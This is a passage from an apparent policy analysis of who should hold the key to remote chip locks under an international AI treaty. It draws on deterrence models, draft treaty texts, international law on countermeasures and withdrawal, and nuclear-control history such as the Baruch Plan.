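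With five independent outside holders, the treaty passes both tests whether a shutdown requires two refusals or three. A two-refusal rule still passes if the target holds a share, but it fails if two holders are close allies, because they can then stop anyone's chips on their own. A three-refusal rule passes with the alliance but fails if the target holds a share. With seven holders, a three-refusal rule would pass even if the target held one share and two of the other six always agreed, with *s* at 0.89 and *w* at 0.01. Three holders acting as a bloc could still stop anyone's chips.

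In the model, a supplier state, an international agency and the host of a consortium's signing machine each count as a single outside holder. Any of them would pass the model's test if it acted in more than three-quarters of justified cases and in fewer than 3 per cent of unjustified ones. An agency with its own inspectors might avoid mistakes more easily, and a powerful supplier state might be readier to act. The model can't show whether either would meet both thresholds.

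Schelling's promise connects the two tests. A state that might lose its chips even if it complied would compare *G* − *sL* with −*wL* rather than with zero, so it would stay only if (*s* − *w*)*L* > *G*. A holder that shut down compliant and departing members equally often would therefore deter nobody. When one refusal is enough to shut down a member's chips, the difference between *s* and *w* is 0.77, and the rule barely deters exit even though shutdown is almost certain for a state that leaves.

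### How far the results depend on the numbers

The answer depends most on how much the target would lose in a shutdown. If a quarter of its useful computing power came from chips without locks, the loss would fall to about 75, and even a certain shutdown would not outweigh the gain from leaving. A treaty that began while unlocked chips were still common would therefore have trouble making the loss large enough, whoever held the key. A target that expected to break the lock would also discount the threat. Deterrence fails if the target puts its chance of breaking the lock above about 10 per cent under the three-refusal rule, or about 23 per cent under the two-refusal rule.

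Holders' willingness to act matters almost as much. Deterring exit takes a 0.75 probability of shutdown, so a single holder must be 75 per cent likely to act. With five holders, each must be about 64 per cent likely to act if shutdown requires three refusals, and about 45 per cent likely if it requires two. If each is only 40 per cent likely to act, only the one-refusal rule deters exit, but that rule also gives compliant states a reason to act against the lock.

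The second test gets harder to pass over time because a state has to protect itself only once but may face many disputes. Under the two-refusal rule, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown rises above 0.03 by the second dispute, while under the three-refusal rule it does so only by the 27th. A long treaty would therefore favour the larger blocking group. But if acting against the lock worked only half the time, compliant states would tolerate a risk of up to 0.06, and even the single holder would pass the test.

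### Why a target might act early

The two conditions treat the key holder's behaviour as a fixed probability. In practice the holder would choose how to act, and it might find it hard to credibly promise restraint. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided peacefully. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which two states both prefer a bargain to war but fail to reach one because neither can trust the other to keep it.

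His example is a pair of gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is shot cannot punish the other later.

In Fearon's model, states A and B divide something worth 1, of which A receives *x*. A wins a war with probability *p*ꜰ if it attacks first and *p*ₛ if it attacks second, and the war costs the two sides *c*ᴀ and *c*ʙ. A holds back only if *x* > *p*ꜰ − *c*ᴀ, and B only if *x* < *p*ₛ + *c*ʙ. No value of *x* satisfies both conditions when *p*ꜰ − *p*ₛ > *c*ᴀ + *c*ʙ, that is, when the advantage of attacking first exceeds the total cost of fighting.

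For a chip lock, suppose A holds the key and B is the target. A would win a confrontation with probability 0.7 if it shut down B's chips without warning, but only 0.4 if B attacked the signing centre first. Either way, each side would lose 0.1 of the value in dispute. A then wants a share of at least 0.6 to hold back, and B will concede at most 0.5, so no peaceful division lasts. If the key shares were spread across several countries, an early attack would achieve less. If that raised A's chance of winning after an attack to 0.6, B would concede up to 0.7, and any share for A between 0.6 and 0.7 would satisfy both. Longer licences would also help, because a surprise shutdown would take effect more slowly, but they would weaken the threat against a state that had really left the treaty.

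The danger can also build up over years. Powell (2006) argues that Fearon's commitment problems, including preventive war, share one basic mechanism. In a preventive war, a state attacks now because it expects its rival to grow stronger and does not trust the rival's promises about how it will behave then. A state that gradually replaces its unlocked chips with locked ones is in a similar position, because each replacement gives the key holder more power over it.

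Such a state may act even when no single year's danger would justify it. Suppose the state expects to lose 1 from wrongful shutdown this year and 8 next year, while acting against the lock would lose it 3 now or 12 next year. Neither year's danger alone justifies acting that year, but by acting now the state loses 3 and avoids an expected loss of 9. It would leave the lock alone only if it expected to lose less than 2 from wrongful shutdown next year. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to AI more broadly and claims that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

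A promise from the key holder might help if the target could believe it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the closely related problem of how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two obstacles. A penalty for breaking a promise may seem large today but trivial once AI has made the state far more powerful, and a state's intentions may change with its leaders or with its new power. A supplier state that held the key to everyone's chips would face both obstacles.

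Patell and Guest find that spending money to show good intentions works badly, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount to avoid an attack while it grew stronger. Public promises help somewhat, but only if voters or foreign governments would punish the state for breaking them. A more promising, though speculative, option is escrow, in which the United States would keep many of its own AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. A supplier state that held the key could likewise place chips abroad as a guarantee against wrongful shutdowns, but it would be hard to decide how many were enough, and the supplier might retake them by force.

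Patell and Guest also discuss guarantees that make an action impossible, not just disadvantageous. They cite Schelling's observation that a state may need to be able to bind itself before it can restrain an opponent. They apply the idea mainly to the capabilities and behaviour of AI systems, but it also applies to a split key. If a shutdown requires refusals from three key holders, a supplier state with one share cannot shut down the chips alone, so it does not have to promise not to. The target still has to trust that the supplier has no influence over two other holders and no hidden way into the chips.

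### What a collective decision tells other states

Other states would decide whether to support the shutdown, stay neutral or help the target find replacement chips. In *Coercion Through IOs*, Thompson (2006) argues that powerful states often pursue coercive policies through international organisations because of the information this gives foreign leaders and their publics. A neutral organisation, one whose members have varied and representative preferences, informs them about the coercing state's intentions and the likely consequences of its policy, which affects how much international support the state receives.

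The mechanism depends on how likely the organisation is to refuse. In an invented example, outsiders think a coercing state is equally likely to have limited or broad aims. If a varied group approves 80 per cent of actions with limited aims and 20 per cent of those with broad aims, its approval raises the probability of limited aims from 50 to 80 per cent. If a group of close allies approves 90 and 70 per cent respectively, its approval raises the probability only to 56 per cent, so approval from close allies would reassure few others.

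Thompson's argument applies only partly to a chip key. With a licence lock, outsiders see chips stop but don't see a group approve anything. The parties would need to publish each holder's decision and reasons to send the signal Thompson describes. An agency or a consortium with open voting might do this more naturally than an automated signing service.

The voting rule also affects what outsiders can learn from a shutdown. If two of five holders can stop the chips, a shutdown shows only that two of them wanted it. Requiring four refusals would send a stronger signal, but in the worked example it would fail to deter exit. One solution would be to let two holders suspend licences briefly and require a larger public vote to extend the suspension. Determining whether collective approval makes coercion more effective requires evidence, such as statistical studies of economic sanctions.

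Even a strong signal to other states might not calm the target. Aims that are limited today could expand later, and joint control, unlike a United Nations vote to support one operation, gives the group a permanent means of coercion.

### When leaving pays in a race

The gain from leaving depends on what the target expects to achieve with its AI. In an appendix to their work on rule-checking hardware, Aarne and Petrie model this as a race between two blocs. If both keep to an agreement, each receives 1. If one breaks it in secret, the other eventually finds out and an unrestricted race begins. Winning is worth *U* and losing is worth zero. With probability *q*, the race ends in a catastrophe, which is worth zero to both. If there is no catastrophe, the side that broke the agreement wins with probability *r*.

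Breaking the agreement is therefore worth *U*(1 − *q*)*r* on average, and neither side wants to break it if

*U*(1 − *q*)*r* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a value of 1.5 for *U* and 0.1 for *q*. The agreement is then stable if *r* is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74, so a bloc would cheat only if its odds of winning were roughly three to one or better. They think verification could probably catch a violation quickly enough to make such odds very unlikely.

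That conclusion depends heavily on *U*. According to the paper, a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put *U* anywhere between 2 and 10. At *U* = 2 the threshold falls to 0.56, only slightly better than even odds. Above about 2.2 the agreement fails even if cheating gives no head start. A greater danger of catastrophe raises the threshold, back to about 0.75 when *U* = 2 and *q* = 0.33. If *q* is above 1 − 1/*U*, which is a third when *U* is 1.5, cheating is not worthwhile even for a bloc that is sure to win.

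Aarne and Petrie support their figure for *q* with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise the 5 per cent to 10 because an uncoordinated race would presumably be riskier and could also cause lesser disasters, such as a great-power war. Governments might not share that view, and whether they cheat depends on their own beliefs.

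They also admit that equating defeat with catastrophe is unrealistic, since most states would rather lose to a human rival than face extinction. If losing were worth 0.3, the threshold would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68. The same inequality applies to joining an agreement. At *U* = 1.5, a leading state with an 80 per cent chance of winning would join only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent, or if the weaker side offered it concessions.

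The model does not include shutdown, but it is easy to add. If the key holder stops the cheater's chips with probability *s*, and a bloc without chips cannot win, the value of cheating is multiplied by (1 − *s*). Suppose winning is worth 2, catastrophe has probability 0.1 and the first to cheat wins 90 per cent of the time. Without shutdown, cheating is worth 1.62 and complying is worth 1, so the agreement fails. It would hold if the probability of shutdown were above 38 per cent. This assumes that the shutdown mechanism works and that the key holder learns of the violation in time.

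Aarne and Petrie think verification-based agreements may nevertheless be more stable than rules that the chips enforce. With verification alone, a bloc that catches its rival cheating can drop the restrictions at once, which keeps *r* near 0.5. With enforced rules, a bloc that has secretly found a way around them can pull ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted.

They see two arguments for enforced rules over verification. First, a verification agreement could collapse suddenly, because both blocs would have large stocks of unrestricted chips ready for a race. Second, only enforced rules would be fast enough if even a few hours of cheating could produce a decisive advantage, though they consider that implausible at present.

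A licence lock with an outside key holder falls between these designs. After a violation, the holder could stop signing licences for the cheater and give everyone else unrestricted ones. But this works only if enough holders remain willing to sign without the cheater. If every holder had to sign, the cheater could use its share of the key to keep its rivals' chips locked.

### The time left to respond

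Aarne and Petrie's model does not include calendar time. The newer *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models how long two countries could keep up a pause in AI development. The country in second place starts six months behind. If it started cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so if it started cheating after 24 months, it would have more chips to use and would need only 5.74 months, even though the visible gap would not have changed.

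In Gan's example, each country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, before subtracting the cost of monitoring, and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats successfully receives 3.2, but one that is caught in time ends up in the race and receives 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. As the time to catch up shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring to maintain that chance. By month 18.9, the monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8.

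In Gan's model, delays in responding shorten the agreement considerably. If a country needs one month to act after it discovers cheating, cooperation lasts until month 14.8, and if it needs two, only until month 10.9. The response in the model is to restart one's own AI programme, not to shut down the rival's chips, but a key holder would face the same time pressure. Waiting a week for old licences to expire would matter little, but a vote that took months could use up much of the available time. This counts against any arrangement where governments must debate each shutdown at length.

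Gan also tests whether the threat to respond is believable. A country that discovers cheating receives a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it restarts. If restarting provoked retaliation that lowered its payoff by more than 0.4, it would keep waiting, and a potential cheater would know that. A key holder faces the same calculation when the target threatens to retaliate.

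Chip locks might slow the growth of the danger in Gan's model. The danger grows because installed computing power doubles every six months. If it doubled every three months, the last workable date would be month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If new chips had locks and the key holders licensed only some of them, a secret programme would have less extra computing power to use.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not predictions. He also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself, but in his calibration a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Mutual racing is also a possible outcome of the model, even when cooperation would be worthwhile.

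### Mutual vetoes and deterrence by sabotage

The main rivals could each hold a veto over the other's chips instead of giving the key to an outsider. Aarne and Petrie describe a system where each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power by refusing operating licences. They don't expect the blocs to do this regularly. The veto is meant to let a bloc that had fallen behind bargain with the leader, which might slow down or share its technology to keep its chips running. They also mention a narrower veto, which would be harder to build, over new kinds of training runs or large new deployments.

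They call this a less explosive variant of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other. Under MAIM, any major state that came close to a dangerous lead in AI would expect rivals to sabotage its project by covert means, cyberattacks or physical strikes, so none would try for such a lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are analysing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks, and that careful management could prevent escalation.

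MAIM needs no treaty, key or special chips, so it could operate while most chips still have no lock. Its weakness is that enforcing it is an act of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that projects might become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, leaving rivals able to threaten only missile strikes, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. A mutual veto avoids this problem because it works through the chip rather than through a gap in the target's defences. But a similar problem would arise if one bloc learned to bypass the lock, because its rival would then have no peaceful way to respond.

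*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) questions whether nuclear deterrence is a good comparison for a race to artificial general intelligence. In nuclear deterrence, a state that is attacked first can still strike back. In the paper's model, a first strike is therefore worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*, where *π* is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of attacking. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize must exceed 102 when the chance of success is 50 per cent, and 910 when it is 10 per cent. The paper argues that the loser of a race to artificial general intelligence could not strike back, because the winner would dominate it in every field, and that this makes waiting dangerous and causes deterrence to fail.

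A mutual veto could restore something like a second strike. If bloc A stopped signing for bloc B's chips, B could retaliate by refusing to sign for A's, as long as B's signing machines did not depend on the chips A had just disabled. B would have to act before A found a way to run without B's signature. The veto therefore works best while both blocs depend on locked chips, and it offers little protection against a state that already has a decisive AI system.

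Supporters of MAIM can reply that promises are even less reliable. Patell and Guest cite Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. They object that this leaves out the possibility that states could build trust by showing restraint. They also note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is, and that Hendrycks and his co-authors put the likelihood near the top of the range.

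The threat of retaliation makes a mutual veto safer against abuse but less credible as an enforcement tool. A bloc that would lose its own chips in return has a strong reason not to shut down its rival's chips during a trade dispute, and the same reason to hesitate when the rival has broken the treaty. A bloc with little AI computing power loses less from a mutual shutdown than the leader does, so its threats would be easier to believe, whether it was demanding safer development or a better deal for itself.

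## What treaty drafts and international law say about the key holder

Four published proposals for an AI agreement are detailed enough to compare who would detect a breach, who would decide on the response and who would carry it out, but none specifies who would keep the private key.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest draft treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. Their treaty bans the largest training runs and requires monitoring of every cluster bigger than 16 H100-equivalent chips. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, governs the treaty, and a Coalition Technical Body does the daily work.

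Remote shutdown appears in a list of methods the Technical Body may use to check what chips are doing. The Council could disable chips without proving a breach if it could not verify compliance. Yet in their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues describe mutual kill switches and licences from several parties as options they left out, which is hard to reconcile with the provisions for remote shutdown.

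*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has many of the same articles but gives the work to a new International Superintelligence Agency. The draft's list of monitoring methods includes on-chip mechanisms but not remote deactivation. The agency could order a state to power chips off, and inspectors would check in person that they stayed off.

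Remote shutdown is much more prominent in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a "Pause Button". The paper does not settle who would issue or refuse chip licences. One ground it gives for refusal is that a chip has come under a new export control. A state that had broken no agreement could then lose chips it had bought legally because a supplier had changed its own rules.

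Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It relies mainly on withholding new chips, which exporting states would sell only to countries whose AI regulation an international agency had certified. Chips already delivered would keep working but become outdated as newer ones appeared. Belfield also suggests an optional lock that needs certificates from a "counterparty", but he doesn't say who that would be. He intends the lock for smuggled chips rather than for a member that leaves the agreement.

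| Proposal | Who detects a breach | Who decides on the response | Who carries it out | Remote shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Members' intelligence services, inspectors, whistleblowers | The US and China by consensus; any single member for "protective actions" | The Council for deactivation, individual members for most other measures | Optional |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Agency inspectors, members' intelligence services, whistleblowers | A council of 15 by majority; any single member for "protective actions" | The accused state under agency supervision, or individual members | Not listed |
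| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Registries, audits and inspections | An unnamed central authority | Whoever issues the licences | Central to the plan |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | An international agency, with chip registries | The agency, by granting or refusing certification | Chip-exporting states | Optional, with an unnamed counterparty |

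### A consortium with the accused at the table

The MIRI Council is a consortium of two members, who can admit others. Scher and colleagues expect any newcomers to be states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, and they keep the group small so that it can act quickly. Belfield's proposal suggests a membership based on the supply chain, in which he counts five places that matter (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea). He thinks the most likely outcome is an agency of US allies without China. Such a group might agree easily, but its members would not be independent of one another, and China would have made no commitment to the group that it could breach.

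Taiwan poses a problem for either version because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would not accept it as a state with its own seat. Scher and colleagues point to how nuclear inspections work in Taiwan, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but accepts inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A similar agreement would put Taiwan's chip factories under the treaty without giving it a vote.

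The Council makes every proactive decision by consensus, and no rule excludes a member accused of breaking the treaty. China would therefore have to agree to a surprise inspection in China, to a finding that it had broken the treaty, and to the deactivation of its own chips. The same is true of the United States. In practice the Council could use remote deactivation only against other countries.

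Any new training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Either government can therefore block the other's new runs above that size, even though neither can use the Council to stop the other's chips.

Protective actions need no prior vote. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, any member may sabotage that state's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft treats such action as a last resort, after sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency. The treaty's own council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus, so an American or Chinese government that had acted could block criticism of itself. Between the two powers, a reversible shutdown would be harder to authorise than an air strike, although a treaty meant to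 limit escalation should make it easier.

One remedy is to ignore the vote of the accused member. In its 1925 opinion on the border between Turkey and Iraq, the Permanent Court of International Justice advised that the League of Nations Council had to be unanimous but should not count the votes of the parties to the dispute. In a council of two, however, this rule would let each power shut down its main rival's chips alone. It only makes sense once the consortium has several members that neither power controls.

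Larger groups often weight their votes. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes and the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone. If four members of a chip consortium had 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes and a shutdown needed 60, shutting down the largest member's chips would require all three others to agree. Barring the largest member from voting would change nothing if the threshold stayed at 60 votes. If the threshold fell to 60 per cent of the remaining votes, or 36, the second-largest member would need only one partner. The treaty would have to specify both who may vote and which votes count towards the total, and the largest member would have a strong reason to oppose leaving its own votes out of that total.

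### An agency's board, staff and host

The International Superintelligence Agency would have a board of 15 states. The five permanent members of the Security Council would hold five seats, and elected members would hold the other ten for two-year terms. Most decisions would need a simple majority and no member would have a veto, so the ten elected members could outvote all five permanent ones. Ten members would make a quorum, so if a majority means a majority of those present, six states could find that a great power had broken the treaty.

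On paper, this board could act against China or the United States, while the MIRI Council could not. The accused country would have only one of the 15 votes. Either government might refuse to join on these terms, or might disobey a ruling against it. The draft's amendment procedure gives them some protection, because a single member can block a change to the main text, including one that added remote shutdown. Under the MIRI treaty, the United States and China could add remote shutdown by themselves, and ordinary members could only make recommendations.

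The board would appoint a Director-General, by a two-thirds vote and for four years, to run the technical staff. In urgent cases the Director-General may tighten certain technical limits alone, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the board approves it. Negotiators could apply the same rule to licences, letting the staff suspend a state's chips briefly while the board decides whether to continue the suspension.

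The staff would also have power because they could delay decisions. Under the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft, a medium-sized training run counts as approved if the agency has not answered within 30 days, although the agency may extend that period. A licence lock reverses this default, because the chips stop if the agency does not issue a new licence. An agency that held the key would need a rule that its machine keeps signing licences unless the board has voted to stop. Otherwise, a backlog could shut down a compliant state's chips.

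Existing agencies mostly find breaches and leave punishment to others. At the IAEA, inspectors report to the Director General, and a board of 35 states decides whether a country has failed to comply. The board reports any breach to the Security Council. The board can also suspend the agency's assistance and ask for the return of equipment, but it cannot impose sanctions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has similar limits. In 2021, its members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation.

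The proposed AI agency goes a little further. Its board can find a violation and require the state to give up hardware, but it can only call for sanctions and recommend protective actions. If it held the key, it could enforce its own findings within days. Governments would then have much more reason to lobby, bribe or threaten its inspectors, and inspectors who knew a finding would halt a country's data centres might hesitate to make one. It seems safer to have the staff publish findings and a separate body vote on the shutdown.

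Separation adds some delay, though perhaps not much. Under both drafts, an accused state has five days to explain itself and must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the board orders an inspection. The inspection, the vote and the days needed for old licences to run out would add to that.

The agency's signing machines would also need a host country. Host governments normally promise not to enter an international organisation's premises, but they still control its electricity, its network connections and its staff's visas. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York, and the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. A meeting can move in a few weeks, but a guarded signing machine could move that quickly only if a second site already existed, preferably in a country with different allies.

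Other governments also have influence through their financial contributions, which the draft bases on the UN scale. Under that scale, the United States and China together pay about 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget, so shutting down either country's chips would put a fifth of the agency's income at risk.

### Legal grounds while the target is a member

A shutdown needs a legal excuse only if the key holder has a duty to keep signing licences. If it has no such duty, as when a supplier state issues licences at its own discretion, refusing a licence is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as ending foreign aid. But compliant states need to be able to rely on their licences, so a serious treaty would oblige the key holder to sign for them. The neatest solution is to limit that duty to members in good standing and specify who decides a member's standing, so that a shutdown applies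 the treaty and needs no separate excuse.

If the treaty has no such clause, the key holder could try to justify a shutdown as a countermeasure, an act that would normally be illegal but is excused as a response to another state's breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of them as customary law.

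A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply, not to punish it. Before acting, a state must normally demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. It must end the countermeasure once the other state complies. If the accusation behind a shutdown turns out to be false, the shutdown itself was illegal.

Only an injured state clearly has the right to take countermeasures. Under some treaties, one state's breach injures every other member because it radically changes their position. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, and a treaty to stop an AI race would probably qualify. The International Law Commission deliberately left open whether states that are not injured may also take countermeasures. Its separate 2011 articles are stricter for international agencies. An agency may take countermeasures against a member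 for breaking the agency's own rules only if those rules provide for them.

The response must also be proportionate to the injury. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute over a dam project on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its part of the work, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting 80 to 90 per cent of the river's water on their shared stretch. The Court found that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. Switching off every AI chip in a country because of one late declaration would probably fail the same test. A shutdown limited to large training clusters would be easier to defend. It would also help keep hospitals running, which matters because countermeasures may not violate fundamental human rights.

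As far as possible, states should choose countermeasures they can reverse. A licence lock fits this rule well because a new signature restarts the chips. The mutual kill switches that Scher and colleagues mention would be much harder to justify because they would permanently shut off the other side's clusters.

Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members may instead respond to another member's material breach by suspending some or all of their own obligations, which could include the duty to sign licences. A material breach is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of an essential provision. The other members can suspend obligations together if they are unanimous. A specially affected member can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender, and any member can suspend its own obligations if the breach changes everyone's position.

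The procedure is slow because it requires at least three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. Suspending too much of the treaty would also backfire, because the offender would no longer be obliged to the suspending states to limit its AI. The sensible course would be to suspend only the licensing duty. China is a party to the Convention and the United States is not, though it accepts many of the Convention's provisions as customary law.

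The Security Council can act without a breach of the treaty if it finds a threat to the peace. Article 41 of the UN Charter then allows it to order measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade or communications. It could order the states that run the signing machines to stop signing. UN members must obey, and the order would override any treaty duty to issue licences. But the order would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China could each veto an order against themselves or their friends, so negotiators would have to agree on a way around the veto in advance, as those of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did with its "snapback" of sanctions.

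### After a lawful exit

A state that withdraws from a treaty under its terms has not breached it. Countermeasures and Article 60 both require a breach, so neither gives the other members legal grounds to shut down that state's chips merely because it has left.

Both MIRI-related drafts try to deal with this before a state's withdrawal takes effect. The state must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say they found no ready precedent for going this far. A government that announced its withdrawal and kept its chips would be violating the treaty throughout the notice period, while still a member. A key holder with the power to act during that year would have a firm legal basis for doing so.

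The position weakens after the year ends. A state remains responsible for what it did as a member, but its old duties do not necessarily continue. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990, New Zealand asked that two French agents be sent back to a Pacific atoll, where France had promised to keep them for three years. The tribunal found that France had broken its promise but refused to order their return, because the three years had expired. Members of an AI treaty could still claim compensation for a breach after the offender left, but they might no longer be able to insist that it give up its chips.

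A licence lock avoids part of this problem. If the duty to sign licences was owed only to members, it ends when the state leaves the treaty, and the key holder can stop signing without needing a legal excuse. An off command is harder to defend because it disables equipment in another country, which that country could call a violation of its sovereignty.

Even a refusal to sign may breach another agreement, such as a sales contract, a trade agreement or an investment treaty. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that cutting aid and trade was not unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs, but that the American trade embargo violated a friendship treaty between the two countries. A key holder would have to check every agreement it had with the target, or make sure that the AI treaty took priority over them.

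The safer basis is the consent that the target state gave when it joined the treaty. Some consent is easy to withdraw. In 2005, the International Court of Justice ruled that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could withdraw its permission for Ugandan troops to be on its territory without any particular formality. Consent in a treaty is more durable, but under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to carry it out unless the treaty provides otherwise.

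A treaty can keep some obligations in force after a state withdraws. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after withdrawal, and investors have brought new claims against Italy since it left in 2016. In Resolution 1887 (2009), the Security Council encouraged nuclear exporters to require a right to take back material and equipment if the buyer later left its inspection agreement. Chip exporters could similarly require every buyer to agree, at the time of sale, that licences would end if its government left the treaty.

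The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a survival clause, but it covers protective actions and not remote deactivation. A state that has left the treaty can still be attacked if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. This power has a weaker legal basis than remote deactivation. The draft bases it on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and few lawyers would count an AI project as one. It is also unclear whether a state can validly agree in advance to let others bomb it. The draft has no clause that lets licences lapse after a state leaves, although such a clause would avoid both problems.

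Such a clause would probably survive withdrawal if it said so explicitly, set an end date and named who could invoke it. The departing government might argue that circumstances had changed fundamentally, but courts rarely accept this. It might also argue that a right to leave when its supreme interests are at stake means little if using that right shuts down its computers. This argument has some political force and might deter a state from signing. A separate chip agreement with no right of withdrawal would be even stronger, but it would be harder to get states to accept it.

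The Security Council remains an option when the target state has not consented. It imposed sanctions on North Korea in Resolution 1718 (2006), after the country announced its withdrawal from the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but they acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's programme.

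None of these rules can force a key holder to sign the authorization that would restart a target's chips, even if the target wins the legal argument. The law matters more for how states respond to the shutdown. If the shutdown is illegal, the target may take countermeasures, and other states have a reason to supply it with chips. A target that consented to the shutdown in advance cannot justify retaliation this way.

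## Control of nuclear weapons, fuel and sanctions

Governments have argued since 1946 over who should control nuclear technology that several states depend on or fear. Five of the arrangements they considered resemble possible ways to hold the key to a chip lock. Two never got beyond proposals and trials, and no state is known to have used another. Evidence of how such control works under pressure therefore comes mainly from American missiles in Europe and UN sanctions on Iran.

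### An authority without a veto

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which a group of advisers wrote for the State Department that March, recommended that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium supplies and run every plant that could make material for bombs. States and companies could still do safer work under licence.

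The advisers did not think the Authority could defend a plant against its host country, since any guard force would be little more than a token. Instead, the treaty would spread the plants among nations, so a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no advantage over others with similar plants on theirs. A seizure would also be obvious, and the state would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war.

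The advisers said little about punishing violators, but Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to a UN commission on 14 June 1946, made punishment central. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for a treaty that fixed penalties in advance for offences such as seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. Any permanent member of the Security Council could veto such a penalty, and Baruch wanted all five to give up the veto in this one field. He thought there would be no time for long debates, because a state that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

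The Soviet Union objected to the order of the plan's steps as well as to the loss of its veto. Baruch offered to dispose of American bombs only after the system of control and punishment was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a proposal to ban the weapons first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. The Soviet Union also expected to be outvoted without a veto. Gromyko told the Security Council in March 1947 that the Soviet people could not count on the goodwill of the majority on a control authority.

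The commission endorsed the plan on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and the plan went no further. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side had changed its position in six months of debate.

Keeping the veto might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and the Wilson Center quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given it up. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government was not interested in the proposals, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history. A state that expects to have a technology soon has little reason to accept outside control of it, whatever the voting rule. China may likewise see little reason to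 accept foreign control over chips if it expects to make good enough ones itself.

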